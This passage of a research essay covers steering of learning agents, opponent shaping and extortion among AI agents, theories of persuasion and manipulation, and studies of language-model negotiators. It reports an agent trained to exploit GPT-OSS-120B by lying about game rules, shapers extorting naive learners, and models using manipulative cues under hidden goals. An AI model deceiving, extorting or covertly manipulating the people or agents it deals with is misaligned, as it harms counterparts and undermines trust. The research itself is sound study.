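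It is unclear how many real bidders learn this way. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's Bing search engine in which most advertisers' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning. But some no-regret learners are not mean-based, and the scheme fails on some of them.

Finding the best possible plan is much harder than finding a profitable one. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, against mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that earns within a small fixed amount per round of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This is a worst-case result, and it does not rule out the plan Braverman's seller used.

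### Checking each choice separately

A game adapted from Deng and colleagues shows how a learner can have no regret and still be easy to steer. The leader chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants the learner to choose Right while she plays Down. But if she commits to Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and she loses 2. She can earn at most 0 by committing.

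Against a mean-based learner, the leader can play Up for 600 rounds and then Down for 600. By halfway, the learner's total is 6 for Left, 0 for Right and −600 for Middle. Six rounds of Down wipe out Left's lead, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now be the best choice in every round, but its total only gets back to 0 at the end of the game. The leader earns 2 a round for almost 600 rounds, or about 1 a round overall.

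The learner earns about 0 in total and could not have earned more by always choosing the same column, so it has no regret. But in the rounds when it chose Right, choosing Middle instead would have earned almost 600. Deng and colleagues call this shortfall "swap regret." A learner's total swap regret is the sum, over all its options, of how much more it would have earned by switching to the best single replacement in every round when it chose that option.

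If a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the leader cannot earn more per round in the long run than she would by committing to her best mixture of moves. In the rounds where the learner chose Right, the leader's moves form some mixture of Up and Down. Because swap regret is low, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, so the leader earned little more in those rounds than she would have by committing to it. The same holds for the learner's other options.

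*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that, in ordinary games, any no-regret algorithm that nobody can manipulate must also have no swap regret. Hartline notes that games where players have private information need a stronger condition. Braverman and colleagues designed one for their buyer, who also checks whether he would have done better by bidding as if the item were worth less to him. The buyer with a value of 50 would then see that he would have done better by stopping at round 800, as the buyer with a value of 25 did. Against buyers like this, the seller does best by charging the usual fixed price.

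A learner can also get this protection by forecasting the leader's next move and choosing the best response to its forecast. If its forecasts are calibrated, so that moves it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, it will have low swap regret.

### What the protection costs

When the learner has low swap regret, the leader can't earn more than a leader's payoff, but she can still lead. The firm that learned to produce 30 would still earn 900 instead of 1,600.

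The protection can also be slow to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that lowers the learner's own payoff only slightly. If the mistake lowers that payoff by 0.01 and the learner's average swap regret is still 0.005, the learner could be making the mistake half the time. The leader could then be earning 0.5 a round even though the learner's regret is close to zero.

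In some games, both sides benefit when the learner is easy to steer. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, point to contract settings where this happens, and ask which algorithms a learner should choose when it does not know what the counterpart wants. They call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every counterpart and clearly better against some. All no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, but in some games exponential weights is not.

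The proof represents each algorithm by a menu, the set of average outcomes that the counterpart can bring about by playing against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, which is contained in the menu of every other no-regret algorithm. A learner with some idea of what the counterpart wants can add mutually beneficial outcomes to that menu while keeping its no-regret guarantee. Infinitely many algorithms are Pareto-optimal, so the theory does not identify a single best one.

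Protection is harder still when the learner has a budget. An advertiser with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend now or save for later, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every sequence of events. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) nevertheless gives an efficient algorithm that limits the counterpart to roughly what she could get by committing to a strategy, plus an excess that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm also learns well whenever the counterpart's behaviour stays stable for a while. It chooses the best affordable response to forecasts that are calibrated in two new ways, because with budgets the kind of calibration that prevents manipulation no longer ensures good learning.

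### Shaping the next update

The learners above choose among moves. A program trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, can instead adjust its whole strategy, including how it responds to the other player's earlier moves. Such a program can learn that cooperating raises its score, which also makes it vulnerable to extortion.

A "naive" learner treats the counterpart's strategy as fixed and changes its own in whatever direction raises its score. In opponent shaping, a player also takes into account how her strategy will affect the counterpart's next change. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with a method called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. If V₁ and V₂ are the two players' average scores, θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define their strategies, and η is the size of the counterpart's learning steps, a naive learner adjusts θ₁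 to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA player adjusts it to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The added term is the counterpart's expected update. Since it depends on θ₁, she can influence it.

A small version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this changes. Suppose he cooperates with probability x, and she cooperates with probability p after he cooperates and q after he defects. All three probabilities start at 1/2, so at first her choice doesn't depend on his. Cooperating more would lower his score, so he will learn to defect.

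If she ignores his learning, raising either p or q lowers her score at a rate of 0.75, so she too will learn to defect. But his cooperation is worth a lot to her, since her score rises at a rate of 3.5 as x increases. Raising p increases his reward for cooperating at a rate of 3, and raising q reduces it at a rate of 4. With η = 0.1, the effects on her score are:

| Change | If he stays the same | Through his next update | Total |
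|---|---|---|---|
| Raise p | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = +1.05 | +0.30 |
| Raise q | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3.5 × −4 = −1.40 | −2.15 |

So she raises p and lowers q, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. LOLA players trained against each other did learn tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this as an example of learning agents rediscovering a strategy from game theory.

### Why the same method can extort

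A shaper has no reason to stop at a fair exchange with a naive learner. Once she has lowered q to 0, he will keep learning to cooperate more as long as p is above 1/2. If she sets p at 0.51, he ends up cooperating in every round, and she earns 3.98 to his 1.53. With tit-for-tat, where p is 1, each would earn 3. He changes his strategy in whichever direction raises his score, so she needs to reward cooperation only enough that cooperating more still raises it.

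If he is a shaper too, his cooperation also depends on hers, so if she holds back half of her cooperation, she will lose some of his. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe the result as mutual extortion that turns into cooperation. Extortionate strategies still reward cooperation, so if both players use one and keep learning, each pulls the other towards cooperating. Press and Dyson's two extortioners ended in permanent defection because neither ever changed its strategy.

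LOLA was hard to apply widely because it requires knowledge of the counterpart's learning rule, looks only one update ahead, and needs computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters. In 2022, Lu and colleagues avoided the first two problems with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS). It treats a series of games as one long game, during which the counterpart keeps learning, and finds by trial and error which strategies earn high rewards over the whole series. M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

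Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, is much simpler. A player's "advantage" from a move is how much better it turned out than that player's average in the same situation. Leaving out the discounting of older and later rounds, the method adjusts how strongly a move is reinforced:

credit for a move = her advantage + β × his advantage × her total advantage so far

Here β sets how much weight the counterpart gets. Suppose a move lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 2, and β is 0.5. If her total so far is 2, the credit is −1 + 2 = 1, and she learns to make the move more often. If her total is −2, the credit is −3, and she learns to avoid it. So she learns to return favours and to withhold them from someone who has treated her badly.

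Later work has taken the method beyond two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applied it to a simulation of climate investment, where it outperformed standard learning agents, including some with extra incentives to invest responsibly. The method kept finding the same solution with up to ten agents, whereas training agents on their combined reward worked only for very small groups. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to shape the counterpart's beliefs instead of its strategy parameters. This improved behaviour in simple controlled games but was less reliable in richer games with hidden roles.

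### Language models that shape each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping on two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The copies played in blocks of five sets, with 20 rounds in each set. The naive copy updated after each set. The shaper updated only after all five and could see a running count of past outcomes, so its training rewarded moves that benefited it by influencing how the other copy learned.

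| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with the shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt, where both do best by coordinating | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive copy ended up far worse off than if it had always defected. A zero-determinant extortioner could not do this to a counterpart that had learned its best reply, since that counterpart would never accept a payoff below 1. The shaper could do it because the naive copy's learning lagged behind. The shaper started by cooperating often, cut back to a level that kept the naive copy cooperating, and then slowly withdrew its remaining cooperation.

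The results in the other two rows came from the same shaping method. For the second row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's rewards, and the naive copy's score against the shaper rose from 0.10 to 2.86. The shaper can steer equally well in both versions of the game, and its goal determines whether the other copy gains. The experiment used only one small model, which could not negotiate or explain itself.

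In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) study a game in which two models exchange messages and then propose how to divide ten coins. The coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, depending on the players' private rock-paper-scissors hands. Since the roles change from round to round, both do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50 a round. If both always claim everything, the coins are split evenly and each earns an average of 27.5.

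Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made every model they tried greedy, including some that started out fairly cooperative. They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, with Advantage Alignment, and compared it with a greedy version and a version trained to maximise the two players' combined reward.

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
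|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined-reward and combined-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined-reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and combined-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the gains from unconditional cooperation in return for much better protection against a greedy partner. They also take somewhat more than an equal share from a partner who always cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned 2.96 out of a possible 3 from mutual cooperation, and 1.0 without the alignment term.

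Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, run at low reasoning effort. The new agent learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along with it. The same training against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, which was far smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, produced cooperation because that agent punished greed.

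The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. Training also requires knowing the other player's rewards, which a company rarely would for a rival's agent.

Weis and colleagues got small neural networks to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without explicit shaping. They trained the networks half the time against each other and half the time against randomly chosen fixed strategies, with no information about which they faced. The networks learned to infer their opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it while their parameters stayed fixed. This kind of adaptation is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

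The researchers then checked each step of the explanation. An agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these adaptive networks learned to extort it, so a system can be extorted even after its training ends. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they became more cooperative. Networks that trained only against each other ended up defecting, as did networks that were told at the start exactly which strategy or kind of player they faced. With that information, the networks no longer had to adapt during the game, and without adaptation neither could draw the other into cooperating.

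## When does persuasion become manipulation or exploitation?

A player shapes a learner by changing what the learner's moves earn. She can also leave the payoffs alone and change what her counterpart believes. According to Kamenica (2019), the three broad ways to influence what people do are to change their incentives (for instance, with payments or threats), make an action easier, or give them information. Economists call the last persuasion.

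### Persuading someone who reasons perfectly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least one half. With no evidence, she acquits everyone.

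The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the result in full. A fully accurate investigation would get him 30 convictions per 100 defendants. He gets more with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted (of 30) | Innocent people convicted (of 70) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
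|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 70 |

When the prosecutor's investigation points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty. She also knows how and why he designed the investigation, but ignoring it would not help her, because she gets 70 verdicts right whether she follows it or acquits everyone. The prosecutor gets all the benefit, much as the seller who charged 99 for the machine got nearly all the surplus.

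Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over the possible results, equal the 30% she started with. Here her belief is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%, which averages to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can bring about any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition.

The prosecutor needs a good model of the judge. Suppose she considers convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one, and convicts only if the chance of guilt is at least 60%. He can still get 50 convictions, 20 of them of innocent people. But if he designs the investigation for a judge who convicts at 50%, she will acquit everyone, and he would have done better with a perfect investigation. Robertson reaches a similar conclusion about judges who fear wrongful convictions. The prosecutor can gain even if the judge's aversion is extreme, as long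 as he does not underestimate it.

### When talk is cheap

The prosecutor's method works because he cannot distort or hide the result. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel had studied the opposite case, in which an informed sender can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. A prosecutor who could only give his opinion would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him.

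Cheap talk can still convey information if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose a client needs between 0 and 100 hours of repair work, with every number equally likely, and only the contractor knows how many. He wants to buy exactly what he needs, and she wants him to buy 10 hours more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from their target. If he believed whatever figure she gave, she would overstate his need by 10 hours, so he cannot take exact figures at face value.

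But he can believe her if she says only whether he needs more or less than 30 hours. He then buys the midpoint of the range she gives, 65 hours or 15. If he needs exactly 30, she would like him to buy 40, which is equally far from both. She therefore prefers 65 when he needs more than 30 and 15 when he needs less, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted him to buy at least 25 hours more than he needs, he could learn nothing from what she said.

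*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between, where the sender can sometimes replace the official report with a message of his choice. With this power, the prosecutor would always substitute a finding of guilt. He could compensate by making the official investigation more accurate, and would still get 60 convictions as long as he replaced no more than three reports in seven. Beyond that point, a finding of guilt would be wrong more often than right, and the judge would stop convicting anyone.

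### Contracts that profit from mistakes

No one in these models is deceived. Little (2023), who reviews formal work on persuasion, considers only targets who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow write of "manipulating" the judge's action, but no other verdict would be better for her given what she knows.

*Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, studies firms whose customers overestimate their future willpower. Suppose a woman expects to visit a gym ten times a month but will go only four times. Each visit is worth 10 to her and costs the gym 3. She accepts a flat monthly fee of 100, so the gym earns 88 and she loses 60. If she had known she would go four times, she would have paid at most 40 and the gym would have earned 28, so the extra 60 comes entirely from her mistake.

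The gym hasn't lied to her or threatened her, but she is worse off than if she had never joined. Real gym members seem to make this mistake. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members who chose a monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi applied the same idea to loans in *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010). In their model, lenders offer cheap terms to anyone who repays on schedule and charge large penalties for small delays. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control borrow too much and then pay the penalties. Competition doesn't protect them, because lenders compete by making the advertised terms cheaper, which encourages more borrowing. In the model, banning large penalties for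 deferring small repayments can make borrowers better off.

In these models, the firm profits from its customers' wrong forecasts of their own behaviour, and that profit would disappear if the forecasts were right. A model of fully rational players can include lopsided deals and even threats, but it can't include manipulation in this sense, because the players make no mistakes to profit from. An economist therefore cannot use such a model to show that manipulation is rare.

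It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call many sales practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they do so because customers make choices that Akerlof and Shiller consider irrational. Some gym members might say they are paying for motivation, though a member who goes four times a month has gained little of it.

### What manipulation is

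Most philosophical accounts describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision 2026). Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum take the bypassing-reason approach and define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

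The view that manipulation is hidden influence fits subliminal advertising well but guilt trips poorly. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing, but many people would still call him manipulative. Defenders of the view can reply that this isn't manipulation, because the parents either gave in to a bad reason they could have resisted or were coerced.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If hiding how the message was produced is enough, all unlabelled AI-generated text would count as manipulation.

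Robert Noggle treats manipulation as closer to trickery. In 1996 he described it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. In 2025 he proposed more simply that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Pressure fits this account if the target gives in against their better judgement.

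Noggle's later view fits the gym contract example, although the gym mostly profits from a mistake its customer was already making. The view fits pressure less easily, because parents who buy the phone may have correctly decided that peace and quiet is worth the price.

Other philosophers focus on the manipulator instead. Claudia Mills (1995) writes that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". In Klenk's view, a manipulator does not care whether the method of influence reveals reasons for the target to do what the manipulator wants.

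Klenk's account raises the most direct problem for best-responding. A seller who chooses her words only for their effect on the price will give a good reason or a bad one, whichever works better. By Klenk's standard, she manipulates the buyer even when she gives the good reason. The standard also covers software that has no intentions, such as a program that tries many versions of a notification and keeps whichever sells the most.

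Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that there is a sharp line between persuasion and manipulation. He thinks influences treat a person as a mechanism to varying degrees, and that much mild manipulation is harmless because it eases awkward social situations. Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates some other right. If so, a complaint about a negotiating program should name that right, and calling the program manipulative adds little.

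### Drawing the line for generative AI

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of persuasive AI-generated text. Rationally persuasive text gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative text exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. The paper treats coercion and exploitation as separate forms of influence and mostly leaves them aside.

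They also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. If someone uses sound reasons to persuade you to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither of you knows the child is allergic to it, only the outcome is harmful. On most accounts, the process of manipulation is harmful even if the person ends up better off.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, because a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame a client's body in the same conversation. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) objects more fundamentally that if most people decide by intuition and feeling, interfering with their rationality is a poor test of whether an influence is wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues partly anticipate this by counting relevant emotions as part of good reasoning, but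 someone then has to decide which emotions are relevant.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google DeepMind, applied these definitions to Gemini 3 Pro and added that rational persuasion needs transparent goals and evidence that withstands scrutiny. The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when they told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

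The second figure depends heavily on how manipulation is defined. The model was pursuing an undisclosed goal, so if hidden intentions count as manipulation, the other 91.2% of its responses were also part of a manipulative conversation.

### What makes an advantage unfair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) discusses a puzzle about unfair advantage from Alan Wertheimer's work on deals that benefit both sides. A hiker lost in the desert agrees to pay $1,000 for a bottle of water. He is much better off than if he had not bought it, but worse off than if he had paid a fair price, and in that sense the seller exploits him.

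This requires some idea of a fair sale. An even split of the surplus can't be the standard. If the hiker values his life at $1 million, he already gets 99.9% of the surplus, and an even split would raise the price to about $500,000.

Another weakness of the Nash solution is that it takes each side's starting position as given. Suppose burglars empty a traveller's hotel room, and she has to sell her phone at once to the only buyer available. The Nash solution divides the gains from that sale, but measures them from the position the burglars put her in.

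Wertheimer's own standard is the price that a competitive market would set if nobody could take advantage of the other side's ignorance or desperation. This standard works well for the water case, but its result for the machine is surprising. If many firms could supply the machine for 60, competition would push the price close to 60, and the "even" price of 80 would look exploitative.

Critics also point out that some advantages are fair. A professor may profit from knowledge that took years to acquire, and a sandwich seller does nothing wrong by charging the usual price to someone who forgot her lunch. So Wertheimer's standard also needs a theory of which advantages are unfair. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so his account would cover the burgled traveller but not the lost hiker.

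### Threats and offers

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer also depends on the choice of baseline. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick compares what the proposer says she will do with what the target could otherwise expect. An offer makes the target better off than that baseline, and a threat makes him worse off.

"Expect" can mean what normally happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the target would prefer, so he calls this a threat.

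Press and Dyson's extortioner raises the same question. A player who always cooperates with her earns more than he would from mutual defection but less than he would from mutual cooperation. The name "extortion" fits the comparison with mutual cooperation better, although the formula measures both players' gains relative to mutual defection.

### Four tactics and one question

Alan Strudler (2005) describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests testing a tactic by asking whether it would still work if the target knew how it worked.

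Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective, and showed some of them live notices that named its tactics and hidden incentives. The beliefs of people who saw the notices moved 78% less towards the model's objective. Most of the model's influence therefore depended on people not knowing what it was doing, though the notices may also have made them distrust its better arguments. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

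A seller asks 99 because she knows that the buyer's limit is 100. Her price would work almost as well if he knew how she chose it, because he would still gain 1 by accepting, although he might refuse out of resentment. It would have helped him much more to know earlier that opening at 70 would reveal his limit, because he could have opened lower.

Suppose the machine is equally likely to be reliable, and worth 100 to the buyer, or unreliable, and worth 70. The seller has test results that show which it is. If they are good, she shows them to him. If they are bad, she says nothing and asks for 84. A buyer who has never heard of the tests thinks the machine is worth 85 on average, so he accepts and loses 14. A buyer who knows she has the results takes her silence as bad news and pays no more than 70.

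Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this kind of suspicion can force sellers to reveal everything they can prove. The prosecutor's tactic works on a fully informed judge because the prosecutor chooses what to investigate before knowing the result, then reports the result in full.

A seller could also wait until the tenth hour of talks to ask for 105, hoping that the buyer is too tired to check his figures. If the buyer sees this coming, he can ask for a break. If he notices only once he is exhausted, he may agree anyway, because knowing that tiredness is impairing his judgement does not make him less tired.

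Michael Cholbi (2014) links such tactics to ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. The evidence for that theory is weak. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues tested it across 23 laboratories in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016) and found almost no effect. But they used short laboratory tasks, so their result is limited evidence about ten hours of bargaining. A seller with enough records of a buyer's past deals could also find the hours when the buyer bargains worst without relying on the theory.

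Finally, suppose the buyer relies on the seller for spare parts that leave him 30 better off, and she threatens to cut them off unless he pays 125 for the new machine. The machine is worth 100 to him, so paying would leave him 25 worse off, but he pays because refusing would leave him 30 worse off. The threat works only if he understands it. The exception is a bluff, which fails if he knows that she would not carry it out.

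If the parts contract was about to end anyway, and she proposed to renew it on condition that he paid 125, her proposal would be an offer. This is because, with the same figures, he would end up 5 better off than with neither the parts nor the machine.

| Tactic | Hidden influence? | Induced mistake? | Unfair advantage? | Category used by El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price just under a known limit | Only if her method of choosing it counts | No | Disputed | Exploitation, if unjust |
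| Showing only favourable facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Wertheimer | Unclear: the facts are true, but the picture is false |
| Offer timed to fatigue | Yes, if he misses the timing | Yes | Yes, for Wertheimer | Manipulation, if it relies on a bias |
| Threat to destroy value | No | No | Yes | Coercion |

The hidden-influence and mistake tests give different results if the seller is open about the timing. If she tells the buyer at two in the morning that he must sign now or lose the deal, she is hiding nothing, but he may still make a mistake he would have avoided after a night's sleep.

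Neither test rules out the threat, which harms the buyer more than the other three tactics. The threat works because of what the seller can do to him, so understanding her methods would not protect him. The same is true of the price of 99 if she can make a final offer. He would be safer with another supplier, or with a parts contract that she could not cancel.

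## Do AI negotiators use what they know about the other side?

A seller who knows that a buyer would pay 100 benefits only if she asks for a price close to that and holds to it when he objects. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether language models do this by changing what an agent learned about its counterpart and comparing the resulting deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which tests models that haggle over prices, notes that bargaining theory predicts an agent should be able to extract surplus if it knows both sides' limits and its counterpart does not.

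### Ten terms of a car sale

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour, warranty and allowance for the buyer's old car. In each trial, the researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. They scored the deal for each side from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

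Each of the four conditions had 100 trials. An informed agent got a list that sorted the counterpart's preferences into critical, important and flexible, with advice on how to use it. The agent was told to offer "JUST ENOUGH to accept" and keep the rest of the surplus.

| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
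| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Having the list did not help the seller in either run.

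These scores appear to cover completed deals only, and talks failed more often when only the seller was informed. If a failure counts as 0 for both sides, the seller's list helped neither of them. The seller's average fell from 0.39 to 0.31 with the list, and the buyer's barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56.

The agents took in what the lists told them. Both models write out their reasoning before each message, and Cosentino and colleagues had a language model record every preference the agent attributed to its counterpart. A record counted as correct if the term was among the counterpart's five most important and the agent had the direction right. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. Informed agents had the answers in their instructions, so this shows that they paid attention to them more than that they could infer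 preferences, but even uninformed agents beat chance. One informed buyer noted before any offer that the seller cared little about the trade-in allowance and the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

To see what the agents did with these beliefs, the researchers measured each new offer against the agent's previous one:

concession = the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms on which the agent mentioned the counterpart's wishes

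own gain = the average of s × Δ over the agent's own top priorities

Here Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term, as a fraction of that term's range. The sign d is +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants the term to be higher and −1 if it thinks the counterpart wants it lower, and s is defined the same way for the agent's own preferences. Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts its price by 0.2, so its concession is 0.2. The seller's top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in allowance. If it leaves the allowance unchanged, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If it also cuts the allowance by 0.4, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = +0.1. A strategic negotiator should make the second kind of offer.

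When the agents conceded something, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had information about the other, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Qwen sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, so knowing the buyer's preferences gave them a more accurate guide to what to give away. Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted, while DeepSeek-R1 buyers moved towards it.

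The measure misses concessions that the other side reciprocates a few turns later, but the final deals show the same pattern. When the two sides preferred different options for a term such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a better price; their prices were within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer gave way.

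In 123 sales of a sedan, the first price that either agent named strongly predicted the final price, while how much the buyer or the seller cared about price predicted it only weakly. The researchers did not set the opening price at random, so this is only a correlation. Still, a selling agent that was using the buyer's priorities would hold out for more from a buyer who cared little about price, and these agents did not.

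Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a template. Before each offer, both agents had to name a term to give up, a term to demand in return and a package that combined the two. Among informed agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance, and the deals came no closer to being efficient. In one negotiation the buyer proposed a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. Both sides' packages made sense by themselves, but the seller's undid the buyer's by offering to include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

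The lists helped the two agents find somewhat better deals as a pair. When both had them, the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053, and with DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. The lists did very little to help either agent get a larger share of the value.

### Exact figures instead of rankings

A ranked list shows what matters most to a counterpart, but not how much the counterpart would give up to get it. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of rough information with exact figures in *Who Should Know What?* They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, and told every agent to maximise its own gains. In the main experiments, copies of the same model played all the roles.

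| Game | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading goods | Own values only | Counterpart's ranking of the goods | Counterpart's exact values |
| Selling one item | Own limit only | That a profitable price exists | Both limits |
| Auction | Own limit only | Rankings of the buyers and of the sellers by limit | Everyone's limits |

In the trading game, each agent starts with more of the good that the other prefers. For example, A might have two units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and two of Y. A values X at 20 a unit and Y at 80, while B values X at 80 and Y at 20.

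| A gives, B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X, one Y | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Two X, two Y | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| One X, two Y | 140 | 40 | 180 |

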